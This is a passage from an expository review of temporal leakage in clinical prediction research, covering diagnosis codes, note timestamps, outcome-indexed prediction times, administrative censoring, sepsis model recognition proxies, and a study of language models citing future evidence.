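Some of that score is surely legitimate. A ruptured abdominal aneurysm, which has an odds ratio of 31, is often the reason a patient comes to hospital, and doctors may know of it within the hour. A model limited to codes for conditions known that early would do better than chance, but nobody can tell from this study how much better. Comparison with published models doesn't settle this either, because those models made predictions at set times and often for different groups of patients. As a partial control, Ramadan and colleagues could have predicted death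 in later stays from the codes of earlier ones, since the database has more than two admissions per patient on average.

Similarly, the review counts studies that used the codes but does not estimate how much the codes raised each study's results. It counts a model with 60 vital signs and one diabetes code the same as a model built on the whole list.

### Diagnoses that were known at admission

The main objection to banning same-admission codes is that many of them describe conditions doctors already knew about when the patient arrived, such as diabetes the patient has had for 20 years. Ramadan and colleagues accept this for chronic conditions carried over from previous visits, and also that staff recognise a burn or a broken leg soon after arrival. Discarding all the codes would remove facts that any doctor would use.

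The final list does not separate old diagnoses from new ones. Doctors may first diagnose a chronic disease during the stay, for example when a scan for back pain reveals cancer. Even an old diagnosis can carry information about the current stay. Albu and colleagues observe that coders may list only the presenting complaint for an emergency visit but add chronic diseases for an inpatient. In a data set that includes both emergency visits and inpatient stays, a code for high blood pressure partly indicates that the hospital admitted the patient.

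A better method is to take the same facts from entries that already existed at the time of prediction. Codes from earlier admissions supply much of the chronic history. A problem list, which clinicians update during care, can supply the rest if each item has a date. MIMIC includes neither the problem list nor dates for the codes, so its users can rely only on earlier admissions. Patients on their first visit will therefore have a blank history, however ill they are. The model will lack the same history in clinical use, so the gap at least matches the conditions it will face.

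### A clinical note

Notes are harder to date because a doctor may begin a progress note at nine in the morning, add to it after lunch and sign it at four. If a researcher dates the whole text to nine o'clock, a prediction at noon can use what the doctor learned at three. MIMIC's discharge summary table, like its laboratory table, has charttime and storetime columns. According to the documentation, charttime is the most useful time for interpreting the note, though not necessarily when the author finished it, and storetime is usually when the author completed and signed it.

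Amendments to notes can also cause leakage. MIMIC stores addenda to discharge summaries as separate notes, but if an extract holds only the final version of a note, a correction made on day 5 appears under the original date. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their software does not track such revisions.

Notes that a researcher might assume are always available can also be late. Banner Health allows 24 hours after admission for the history and physical examination, the note in which a doctor first describes the patient's case. A model that runs 12 hours after admission may therefore not have this note, although nearly every finished record contains one.

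Some dating errors make information look newer than it is. Martin-Loeches and Cai's *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), on using the language of intensive care notes to detect deterioration, cites an audit in which 92.7% of trainee doctors' progress notes contained copied text. Because copied text is older than the note that contains it, it makes the predictor stale but doesn't give the model information from the future.

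### Words that anticipate going home

Discharge summaries are the most obvious leak in free text, because they recount the whole stay and how it ended. Researchers commonly exclude them and filter the remaining notes by date. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, examined whether this is enough when predicting which patients at one American hospital would go home the day after elective spine surgery. The training, validation and test sets together contained 1,956 patients, of whom 438 went home the next day. The paper gives its cohort as 1,251, which is the size of the training set alone.

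Cho and colleagues first fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a language model pre-trained on medical text, on notes that had passed the date filter. They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word raises or lowers a prediction. "Discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the words with the most influence. The team's second paper on the same patients, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), gives typical phrases from notes written on the day of surgery, such as "likely home POD1", where POD1 means the first day after the operation. Finally, Cho and colleagues masked the influential discharge words in the training notes and retrained the model.

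| Model | AUROC | Share of next-day discharges found | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, unmasked | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| Notes, masked | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| Structured data only | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted risks, so lower is better. After masking, the model ranked patients slightly less well and found fewer of the next-day discharges, but its risk estimates were more accurate.

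The loss of 0.03 in AUROC is small, perhaps because the discharge words mattered less than the SHAP analysis suggested. The model may also have recovered their meaning from the remaining text. In the second paper's example, masking removes only "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" and leaves "home". Cho and colleagues did not mask random words for comparison, so masking any words might have had the same effect. Neither held-out set contained more than 88 next-day discharges, too few to measure such a small difference precisely.

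The date filter was also flawed because it depended on the discharge date, which the model was supposed to predict. For patients who went home the day after surgery, Cho and colleagues kept only notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, they dropped notes from the day before discharge onwards, so a patient who left on day 5 could contribute notes up to day 3. A mention of the second day after surgery could therefore appear only in the notes of patients who had stayed longer. The model used at most 512 word fragments per patient, which may have reduced the effect.

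They also combined the notes with structured data and reported that, after masking, the tree-based models no longer predicted any discharges at the usual threshold. That result is hard to use because its precision figures imply that about 4% of patients went home the next day, against 22% in the rest of the study.

It is also debatable whether "likely home tomorrow" is a leak. If the surgeon wrote and signed it on the day of surgery, it was available at the prediction time and the rule allows it. The second paper acknowledges that some of the masked language is legitimate planning, and that its method cannot distinguish planning from leakage. The answer depends on who will use the model. A bed manager who does not read surgical notes could benefit from a model that extracts the surgeon's expectation from hundreds of them, but the surgeon would learn nothing from it. A study would mislead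 its readers if it presented the resulting AUROC as evidence that the model can predict recovery without relying on the surgeon's expectation.

### Comfort care and the last two days

In notes about dying patients, the phrases that can leak the outcome concern comfort care, limits on treatment and family meetings. Martin-Loeches and Cai consider such language the main source of leakage in research on the tone of clinical notes, because it is also the most emotionally charged. In their view, a model that detects it is picking up a decision the care team has already made, rather than foreseeing death. They want researchers to check that every note was written before the prediction time, and to remove or flag passages about decisions made after it.

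They also recommend repeating the analysis once without the last 24 hours of each admission and once without the last 48, to see how much of a model's performance depends on text written close to the end. They acknowledge that this removes signal along with the leak, because real signs of deterioration also appear in the final day or two of a fatal stay.

The invented patient who died at hour 100 illustrates both effects. Dropping her last 24 hours removes everything after hour 76, including the palliative care consultation at hour 90, but keeps the notes about the lactate of 6.4 at hour 60 and the vasopressors at hour 62. Dropping her last 48 hours also removes those notes, leaving a record in which she looks well. If a model's AUROC fell sharply between the two analyses, a researcher could not tell from the fall alone whether the model had relied on discussions of dying or on the signs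 of shock.

Martin-Loeches and Cai treat the analyses that leave out the final days of records as a bound on the leakage, and report them beside the full analysis. They prefer to check individual notes, removing passages about decisions already taken and keeping the clinical observations. This is more precise but takes more work, because someone has to judge each passage. Cutting whole days is quick, but it cannot be done at the bedside because nobody knows which 48 hours will be the last.

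### Language models with the complete record

A large language model can use later information without being trained on leaked data if the evaluator pastes the finished case into the prompt and asks what should have happened on day 1. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running the same models on the same patients in two ways.

The study used 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital and divided each into checkpoints, one at admission and one for each later day with new results. In the stepwise condition, a model received only the evidence released by each checkpoint. In the complete-record condition, it received all the objective evidence at every checkpoint, plus an instruction stating the time at which it was supposed to be deciding. Both conditions left out the clinicians' own assessments and plans.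 The five models were GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-3-27B and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B.

To detect the use of later evidence, Chen and colleagues gave each piece of evidence a random four-character code and required the models to cite the codes they relied on. A model that cited a result from day 4 in a decision for day 2 had used information from the future. Although the models were told the time of each decision, 52.8% of complete-record decisions before the final checkpoint cited evidence that did not yet exist. A language model that checked the decisions for such reliance flagged 51.2%, ranging from 21.6% for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B to 83.9% for MedGemma-27B, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.8%. These are minimum figures, because a later result can influence a decision without being cited.

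A second language model then evaluated the quality of each decision, using the patient's final diagnosis but otherwise only the evidence available at the checkpoint.

| Measure | Stepwise evidence | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable final diagnosis | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Earlier decisions that already named the final diagnosis | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Earlier decisions defensible on the evidence at the time | 69.7% | 41.9% |
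| Runs with at least one unacceptable earlier decision | 55.3% | 88.7% |

The two groups scored equally on final diagnosis, as expected, because both had the same evidence by the last checkpoint. An evaluation that scores only the final answer would therefore miss the problem. With the complete record, earlier decisions scored slightly better against the final diagnosis but were much worse when judged by what could be known at the time. For example, Gemma-3-27B ordered 0.67 fewer immediate tests and 0.53 more treatments per patient at admission with the complete record than without it, as one would expect of a model that already had access to the test results.

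Part of the fall in defensible decisions comes from the scoring, because the judge marks down any claim that the evidence at the checkpoint does not support. Such claims made up most of the additional faults in the complete-record condition. When physicians rated a sample of stepwise decisions, their agreement with the judge on which were unacceptable was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The citation count is the firmer of the two findings because it does not depend on a judge.

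Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on ASCENT, a public set of teaching cases in which findings appear in stages. Adding each case's later findings to the prompt raised the pooled F1 score from 0.480 to 0.528. The gain was 0.072 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.075 for MedGemma-27B, but only 0.015 for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With 180 items per model, only Gemma-3-27B's gain was clearly distinguishable from chance. When a different language model scored the same answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain rose to 0.067.

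## Prediction times chosen with knowledge of the outcome

Even when researchers use each entry only from the time it became available, they can leak future information into a model through their choice of prediction time. Many choose it by counting back from the outcome. To build a model that warns of death a day ahead, they take each patient's time of death, subtract 24 hours and use everything on record by then. For the invented patient, who died at hour 100, this puts the prediction at hour 76, after the lactate of 6.4 and the start of vasopressors. Nobody on the ward could have chosen that hour at the time, because nobody knew she would die exactly 24 hours later.

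### Counting forwards and counting back

Let $s_i$ be the time at which patient $i$ was admitted and $e_i$ the time at which the stay ended, in death or discharge. A researcher who counts forwards sets the prediction time at

$$t_i = s_i + c$$

where $c$ is a fixed delay, such as 12 hours. A researcher who counts back sets it at

$$t_i = e_i - d$$

where $d$ is the intended warning time. Staff can work out $s_i + c$ for anyone on the ward, but they learn $e_i - d$ only when the stay is over.

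Counting back from the outcome also makes the prediction task easier. Patients who died appear in the data exactly $d$ hours before death, and survivors appear $d$ hours before going home, when most are clearly recovering. The model learns to distinguish the last day of a fatal stay from the last day of a successful one, but many patients on the second day of a long illness don't resemble patients near either death or discharge.

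When prediction times are set relative to a diagnosis, all the cases are observed the same length of time before it, while the controls (people who never get the diagnosis) could be at any point in their lives. *Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes future cases as moving along a trajectory away from the healthy population. Their measurements differ more and more from those of controls as the diagnosis approaches, so a study that observes all of them shortly beforehand includes only the period when they are easiest to distinguish from controls. Fixed characteristics such as genes are unaffected because they don't change over time.

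Studies that start from patients with a known outcome and look back can miss early warning signs, as the early research on Lyme disease shows. The infection begins with a tick bite, continues with a ring-shaped rash and ends in arthritis. Researchers described it in 1976 by starting from patients with arthritis and looking back. They recognised the rash as a warning sign but not the earlier bite. A doctor who relied on their findings would have reassured a patient with a fresh bite.

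*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, from November 2025, still sets prediction times by counting back from later events. For people with cancer, it uses the point exactly 12 months before their first recorded diagnosis and treats it as a prospective time point. For controls, it uses the point 24 months before the last recorded medical condition, to make an undiagnosed cancer less likely. It excludes every entry made on or after the prediction time, so all the predictors precede that time. However, a clinic could not calculate either date during a patient's visit, because both depend on later records.

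### Death and low potassium in intensive care

Sherman and colleagues compared counting forwards from admission with counting back from a later event, using MIMIC-III, an earlier release of MIMIC. To predict death in hospital, they used 49,909 adult admissions, of which 5,244 ended in death, and made a prediction either 12 hours after admission or 24 hours before death or discharge. To predict a potassium result below 3.5 mmol/L, they made predictions either every 12 hours from admission or 12 hours before each potassium test. They trained a simple linear classifier on three quarters of the admissions, tested it on the rest and repeated this for 100 random splits.

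| How the researchers set the prediction times | AUROC, death | AUROC, low potassium |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing both counted back from the event | 0.963 | 0.897 |
| Training counted back, testing forwards from admission | 0.831 | 0.740 |
| Training and testing both forwards from admission | 0.882 | 0.829 |

For death, the 0.963 comes from a model that makes one prediction per admission, while the 0.831 and 0.882 come from models that predict repeatedly during the stay, so the gap between 0.963 and 0.831 does not measure inflation alone. For potassium, the event-indexed model's performance fell by 0.157 on the realistic test set. The two potassium test sets also have different labels, because only the realistic one needs carried-forward results, so some of that fall may have nothing to do with the prediction time.

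The comparison between the lower two rows is firmer because both models were evaluated on the same realistic test. Training on event-indexed examples lowered the AUROC by 0.051 for death and 0.089 for potassium. Counting back from the event therefore inflates measured performance when it is used to build the test set, and makes the model perform worse in clinical use when it is used to build the training set.

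Sherman and colleagues also tried a design that makes predictions every 24 hours, counting back from the end of the stay to admission. Its score was not unusually high, even on a test set built the same way. They explain that the single-prediction design included only the easiest moments, just before the end of the stay, while this one covered every stage. The single-prediction design's inflated score therefore came mostly from leaving out the harder moments.

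Choosing prediction times without knowledge of the outcome does not guarantee that a model will work well throughout a stay. When Sherman and colleagues trained a model only on predictions made 12 hours after admission and then used it throughout the stay, its AUROC was 0.821, slightly below that of the event-indexed model. Early in a stay, patients have short records and have had little treatment, so what a model learns from them does not carry over well to day 10.

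Some events can serve as a reference point if they have already happened when the model runs. In another experiment, Sherman and colleagues predicted the potassium value each time staff ordered the test. A hospital can do this because the order triggers the prediction. The AUROC was 0.738, even though the result was due soon. The researchers suggest that clinicians order an extra test when they suspect the value has changed, which makes the result harder to predict. They warn against comparing this AUROC with those for predictions made every 12 hours.

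### Predicting childbirth

Yuan and colleagues tested event-indexed training on childbirth because its course is well understood. An insurance record contains little that points to a delivery before the woman becomes pregnant, and a great deal afterwards. The researchers used 2015 claims from Aetna, an American health insurer, and selected 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 who did not give birth that year, matched on age and postal area.

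They then took two one-month windows from each woman's claims. The event-indexed window was three months before the delivery or, for controls, three months before a matched baseline date. The other window was January 2015 for every woman. They trained a logistic regression model on a list of the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions in the window, and a recurrent neural network on up to 20 of these entries in order.

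| Training window | Test window | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before delivery | Three months before delivery | highest |
| Three months before delivery | January | collapsed |
| January | January | in between |

Three months before delivery, a woman is about six months pregnant, and her claims are likely to show it. A model trained on such windows learns to predict delivery from signs of pregnancy. A woman who gives birth in November was not yet pregnant in January, so the model, applied to her January claims, classifies her as a control with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues traced much of the collapse to such false negatives. The models trained on January data gave uncertain predictions for women who delivered from October to December, which was appropriate because their January claims could not show whether they would give birth.

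The neural network beat logistic regression when both were trained and tested on event-indexed windows, but did worse when the same models were tested on the January data. A likely reason is that the neural network, being more flexible, had fitted the patterns of late pregnancy more closely, and these patterns did not help it predict outcomes for women in early pregnancy or not yet pregnant. A team that compared the two methods only on event-indexed data would have chosen the wrong one.

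The same 60,000 women appear in all three pairings, so the change in timing explains the collapse. Yuan and colleagues present childbirth as an extreme case, in which the record changes almost at once. The collapse might be smaller for an illness that develops over many years, because the illness would leave earlier traces and a model trained close to the diagnosis might still recognise some of them.

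### Where to stop the clock for patients without the event

Patients who never have the event have no event time to count back from, so the researcher has to decide where their records should end. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common but faulty choice, which is to use records from admission to onset for patients with sepsis and from admission to discharge for everyone else.

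Suppose that each record ends at the onset of sepsis, usually on day 3, or at discharge for patients without sepsis, usually on day 8. The length of the record then predicts sepsis regardless of the vital signs, and so does the number of tests and drug doses. Events that come shortly before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, appear almost only among the controls, because the records of patients with sepsis end before they recover. At the bedside every record starts short, so the model would rate nearly all new patients as high-risk and then lower its estimate as the days went by, even for someone who was getting worse.

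To remove this difference, some researchers give each control a pseudo-event time, an invented time that stands in for the event. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) did this in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* to predict cardiac arrest from clinical notes. They used 8,931 admissions in MIMIC-III, 205 of which had a documented arrest with a recorded time. For these cases, they kept the notes from admission until six hours before the arrest. For each control, they set the pseudo-event time by randomly drawing one of the cases' intervals from admission to arrest, provided it fitted within the control's own stay. A language model read the notes and made a prediction, which a small classifier then corrected.

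The matching fixes the problem in the sepsis example. Cases and controls now have records of similar length, and their distributions of time since admission largely overlap. Most controls' records also end mid-stay, so signs of an approaching discharge become rarer.

Some differences remain. A control who stayed two days can only receive an early pseudo-event time, so the late ones all come from patients with long stays. Drawing the time also requires the discharge date, and the formula rules out the last six hours of a control's stay, although a model in use would run during those hours too. According to the text, notes for controls stop six hours before the pseudo-event, as they do for cases, but the formula lets them run up to the sampled time. If the program followed the formula, a control had six more hours of notes than a case with the same sampled interval.

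Matching the controls also doesn't change the prediction times for the cases, which are still exactly six hours before an arrest. The model gets no examples of the same patients two days earlier, when they were already ill but no arrest was imminent. Bulgakov and Turchin state that their approach prevents temporal bias, but the controls in the childbirth experiment also had matched dates, and the event-indexed models still failed on the January data.

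Even so, the cardiac arrest results were modest. After correction, the system found 42.5% of the arrests in the test set, and 4.4% of its alarms were correct. These figures are based on one prediction per admission. If a hospital instead ran the system every six hours during a seven-day stay, it would make 28 predictions, and for a patient who had an arrest, only one would fall in the six hours before it. An arrest would then follow within six hours of about 0.08% of predictions, compared with 2.3% in the study. If the system detected arrests and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the study, about one alarm in 600 would be correct.

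### Selecting admissions backwards and forwards

When patients are admitted to hospital many times, counting back from the outcome also determines which admission enters the study. Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs (2020) measured the effects of this at a New York hospital in *Estimating real-world performance of a predictive model*. They used admissions between 2013 and 2016 to build a model that predicted whether an admitted patient would die or enter hospice care within a year.

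Major and colleagues trained a random forest under both a backwards and a forwards design. The backwards design uses the selection rule from an earlier palliative care model, which keeps one admission per patient, the one nearest to 12 months before death or, for survivors, before the last contact with the hospital. The forwards design uses every admission and records whether the patient died within the following year, so a patient can appear several times, first labelled as surviving the year and later as dying within it. They tested each model on a random sample of patients, on new patients from 2016, and on a common set of admissions from 2017 that was meant to resemble actual use.

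| | Backwards | Forwards |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions kept, of 98,946 | 23,579 | 92,148 |
| Of these, followed by death or hospice care | 1,272 | 7,451 |
| AUROC, random test set | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| AUROC, new patients from 2016 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| AUROC, 2017 admissions | 0.832 | 0.883 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, 2017 admissions | 0.416 | 0.565 |

The designs look equally good on the random test sets, but on the 2017 admissions they differ by 0.051 in AUROC and by 0.149 in the area under the precision-recall curve. Major and colleagues also chose alarm thresholds on the test sets and applied them to 2017. Under the backwards design, precision and recall differed drastically from what they had expected, and the direction of the difference depended on the threshold. Under the forwards design with a later test set, the model consistently did somewhat better than expected, which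 is the safer error for a hospital deciding whether to install it.

Only part of the difference comes from the prediction time. The forwards training set was nearly five times as large, and Major and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the extra data. The 2017 set was also selected using knowledge of the future. It left out surviving patients whose records stopped within a year, which reduced it from 29,382 admissions to 17,868. Because it kept everyone who died, the share of deaths rose to 13.7%, against 8.5% among all admissions from 2013 to 2017. The area under the precision-recall curve rises with the share of positive cases, so neither design would be likely to reach its 2017 figure on all admitted patients.

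Backwards selection also caused the number of survivors' admissions to rise over the four years, while the number of admissions before death did not. Deaths were spread fairly evenly over the calendar, but survivors' last contacts clustered towards the end of the study period because people who are alive and live nearby keep coming back. A model that can infer an admission's date from its contents can use the date to recognise survivors. This may be one reason the backwards model's score fell on the 2016 patients, who all came from a single year.

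### When follow-up ends on a fixed day

Calendar dates can leak the outcome even when the researcher chooses prediction times by counting forwards. Most studies stop collecting outcomes on a fixed day, such as the day of data extraction, so they omit the patient's later history. Statisticians call this administrative censoring. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* how a model can exploit that fixed day.

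Let $\tau$ be the last day of follow-up and $D_i$ the date of patient $i$'s scan or record. The study can follow this patient for at most

$$A_i = \tau - D_i$$

Suppose the task is to predict cancer within five years and follow-up ends in August 2020. A woman screened in 2018 who develops cancer in 2019 counts as a case. If she stays healthy, the evaluation excludes her, because she has not been followed for the five years needed to count as a control. Scans taken after August 2015 therefore include only cases, and a model that assigns high risk to recent scans will score well even if it cannot detect signs of cancer.

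The model can infer the period a record comes from without the date as a predictor, because scanners, laboratory methods and paperwork change over the years and leave traces in the data. In American hospital records, the 2015 change of coding system separates earlier records from later ones.

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation of 10,000 patients, in which the predictors carried information about the date but none about the risk of the event. The correct AUROC was therefore 0.5, but two of the three model types scored 0.73 and 0.74 at five years. The third, a Cox model (the standard regression for the time until an event), scored near 0.5. When the simulation also gave recent healthy patients shorter documented follow-up, as often happens when staff confirm health only at the next visit, all three scored above 0.8.

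They then used 25,511 screening mammograms from 8,702 women, taken between January 2013 and August 2020. In the first version of the data, follow-up also ended in August 2020. In the second, they extended follow-up to August 2025 and trained the same network again on the same images.

| Prediction horizon | Scans too close to the end of follow-up | AUROC of scan date alone | AUROC of image model | AUROC after extending follow-up |
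|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 3 years | 56% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 73% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 86% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

With the shorter follow-up, the model seemed to predict better at longer horizons, which is suspicious because the distant future is normally harder to predict. With the longer follow-up, its AUROC was 0.68 at every horizon, and the scan date alone scored no better than 0.55. The extension also changed which women counted as cases and controls, so the leak does not explain all of the fall from 0.86 to 0.68. But it was almost certainly the main cause, because the date alone lost nearly all its predictive value. In use, every new scan is the most recent one yet, so a model that had learned to associate later scan dates with higher risk would tend to overestimate everybody's risk.

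A real trend can produce a similar pattern. If a disease is becoming more common, later patients do have a higher risk, and the date is a legitimate predictor. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend first checking whether a separate model can recover the date from the predictors, how many records lie too close to the end of follow-up, and how well the date alone predicts the outcome.

Their remedy is to require at least $n$ years of possible follow-up after the latest record in the data set when a model predicts $n$ years ahead. Researchers can meet this requirement by waiting to collect more outcomes, dropping recent records or predicting over a shorter horizon. Waiting worked best in the simulation. When recent healthy patients also had poorer documentation, waiting lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.51, whereas dropping recent records left it at 0.63. A common statistical correction, which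 gives extra weight to patients with longer follow-up, barely helped because it cannot add the healthy controls missing from recent years.

### Choosing times that a clinic could also choose

Yuan and colleagues found similar distortions in published findings that link heart attacks to a blood protein and to olive oil. They propose three ways to avoid the problem. One is to randomly vary how long before the event each prediction is made, so that the cases cover every stage leading up to it. This works only if the longest interval plus the observation window exceeds the whole transition from health to disease. For childbirth, the two together must exceed nine or ten months. For most chronic diseases, nobody knows how long the transition lasts.

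The Broad Street cholera outbreak of 1854 in London illustrates the difficulty. Henry Whitehead, a clergyman, asked the families of victims about their use of a water pump over a period that began one to ten days before each death. Cholera develops within five days of infection, so his questions covered the relevant time. For typhoid fever, which can take 30 days to develop, the same questions would have missed many relevant exposures.

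Another way is to take several windows from each case and weight them so that cases keep their natural share of the data. Without the weights, people with long records would dominate. Sherman and colleagues had this problem with their forward-counting model for death, where long stays produced many more training examples than short ones. Drawing six examples at random from each patient raised the AUROC from 0.882 to 0.900.

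The remaining option is to start each patient from a date that can be identified at the time, such as a birthday, the first day of a month or a particular operation. The time from prediction to event then varies between patients, as it does in the clinic. Rolling and landmark designs extend this approach by repeating the prediction at set times.

Choosing cases by their outcome is practical when the outcome is rare, because it keeps every case and needs only a sample of the controls, but it also changes the model's score. Xie, Puttock and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, trained the same kind of network on the same predictors under two designs. In the cohort design, they followed 199,010 Californian adults with mild asthma for a year from a reference date, and 6.5% had a serious attack. In the case-control design,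 they sampled asthma visits according to whether an attack followed within a year, and 22% of the visits were cases. The mean AUROC was 0.70 in the cohort data and 0.85 in the case-control data. Among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 14% had an attack in the cohort data and 64% in the case-control data.

Each of these models was tested only on the same kind of data it was trained on, so the gap of 0.15 does not show which would work better in a clinic. In *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes*, Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for cancers of the digestive tract in younger adults. They trained three types of model on two cohort designs and five case-control designs, then tested all of them on a later cohort that represented the intended use. The case-control models generally looked better in internal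 testing, but on the later cohort the result depended on the type of model. For penalised logistic regression, a cohort design gave the best area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.068. For gradient boosting and a small neural network, the best results came from a case-control design in which prediction times were set by counting back from the diagnosis, with areas of 0.086 and 0.070 respectively.

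Training on event-indexed cases can therefore help when cases are scarce, and Sherman and colleagues allow such cases in training but not in testing. The predicted risks still need correcting, because cases are much more common in the training data than in practice. About 9% of the patients in the case-control training data had cancer, against 0.12% to 0.17% in the cohorts, and Fan and colleagues' raw predictions greatly overestimated the risk in the later cohort. Recalibration brought the estimates closer to the observed frequencies and largely preserved the ranking of patients, but some miscalibration remained.

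## When the record already shows that clinicians suspect the condition

At hour 24, someone has ordered a second lactate test for the hypothetical patient, but her doctors don't have the result yet. The order was recorded before the prediction time, so the rule allows a model to use it. Doctors often order lactate because they are worried about a patient, so a risk score that rises because of the order reflects their worry and may tell them nothing new, even if the prediction is accurate.

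A recognition proxy is a recorded act, such as ordering a blood culture, that researchers take as a sign that clinicians already suspected the condition. By counting only the predictions made before that act, researchers can estimate how well a model works when nobody has noticed the illness. Most of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Clinicians try to treat sepsis early, often before the patient meets any formal definition of it.

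### One sepsis model with three cut-offs

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The original version is a logistic regression, with antibiotics among its predictors, that gives every patient a score from 0 to 100. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the software produced a new score every 20 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 stays (4.9%).

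Kamran and colleagues scored each hospital stay by the highest value it reached before a cut-off, which imitates an alarm that sounds the first time the score crosses a threshold. They compared three cut-offs, the earliest of which was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, if it came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. In the table, sensitivity is the share of septic stays that reached the hospital's alarm threshold of 6, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged stays that involved sepsis.

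| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 comes from excluding scores recorded after the patient became septic. When all scores up to discharge are included, a stay counts as a correct prediction even if the model's score rose only after sepsis had begun.

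The scores behind the 0.62 already precede the sepsis criteria, so the fall to 0.47 has a different cause. Here Kamran and colleagues removed the period in which clinicians had started to act. In 84.8% of septic stays, at least one of the four orders came before the patient met the criteria. Without that period, the alarm did no better than picking patients at random, since its positive predictive value of 5% is about the share of sepsis among all stays.

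Kamran and colleagues also tested each order separately as the cut-off. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when they excluded scores after the order for a blood culture, which doctors tend to request when they strongly suspect an infection. It barely changed, at 0.61, when they used the order for fluids. Only 29% of septic patients had a fluid order, and it typically came a few minutes after they met the sepsis criteria, so this cut-off removed few scores.

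### How much of the fall comes from clinicians' actions

An earlier cut-off removes clinicians' actions from the model's input, but it also leaves the model with less data. The median septic patient had 79 laboratory and drug orders on record when the criteria were met and 22 at the first of the four orders. Kamran and colleagues tried two ways of separating these effects.

They divided the septic stays into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before the first treatment order than on those made before the sepsis criteria were met, but the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose. They also built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cut-offs, a drop of 0.09, which is more than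 half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of what the Epic model gained from clinicians' actions. It could be too low, because nurses measure vital signs more often in patients who worry them, so the comparison model may have gained from clinicians' actions too.

The length of the periods can itself move the AUROC, because the highest score, like the whole-stay lactate maximum, tends to rise with the length of the record. Suppose the scores were pure noise, drawn independently from one distribution. If a septic stay has $n$ scores and a stay without sepsis has $m$, the highest of all $n+m$ scores is equally likely to be any of them, so the septic stay wins the comparison with probability

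$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

The median septic patient met the criteria after 5 hours and had 15 scores by then, while the median patient without sepsis stayed 86 hours and had 258. A worthless score would have an AUROC of 15/273, or about 0.05. If scores are counted up to discharge, the bias reverses, because septic patients stayed for a median of 268 hours. The same worthless score would then have an AUROC of 0.76.

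Real scores change slowly from one reading to the next, so the true effect is much smaller than in this calculation, but it is in the same direction. It could explain why the model did slightly worse than chance before treatment. The size of the effect depends on where the records of patients without sepsis ended, which Kamran and colleagues do not state in the main text. These patients never met the sepsis criteria, so their scores presumably ran to discharge, at least in the analysis that gave 0.62. If so, part of the fall from 0.87 to 0.62 may also come from the change in the length of the septic patients' records.

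The four orders are also imperfect signs that clinicians suspect sepsis. Among septic patients who received antibiotics, a quarter had them ordered more than 11 hours before they met the criteria. Some of those orders may have been for something else, such as routine protection before surgery. Of the lactate orders, 38% came from order sets, which are standard bundles of requests, rather than from a doctor's decision to request that test. When an order was unrelated to sepsis, the cut-off discarded scores from a time when nobody suspected it.

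### The revised Epic model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and each health system can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had retrained it. They then repeated the analysis with an earlier cut-off, the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, whenever one preceded the sepsis criteria.

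| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before recognition proxy | Median stay without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.7 days |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.0 days |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.2 days |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.2 days |

The fall of 0.01 to 0.03 is far smaller than the 0.15 in Kamran and colleagues' study. Some of the improvement must come from the model itself, because Wong and colleagues scored the original version on the same visits and the new version did better at every site, both before the criteria and before the proxy.

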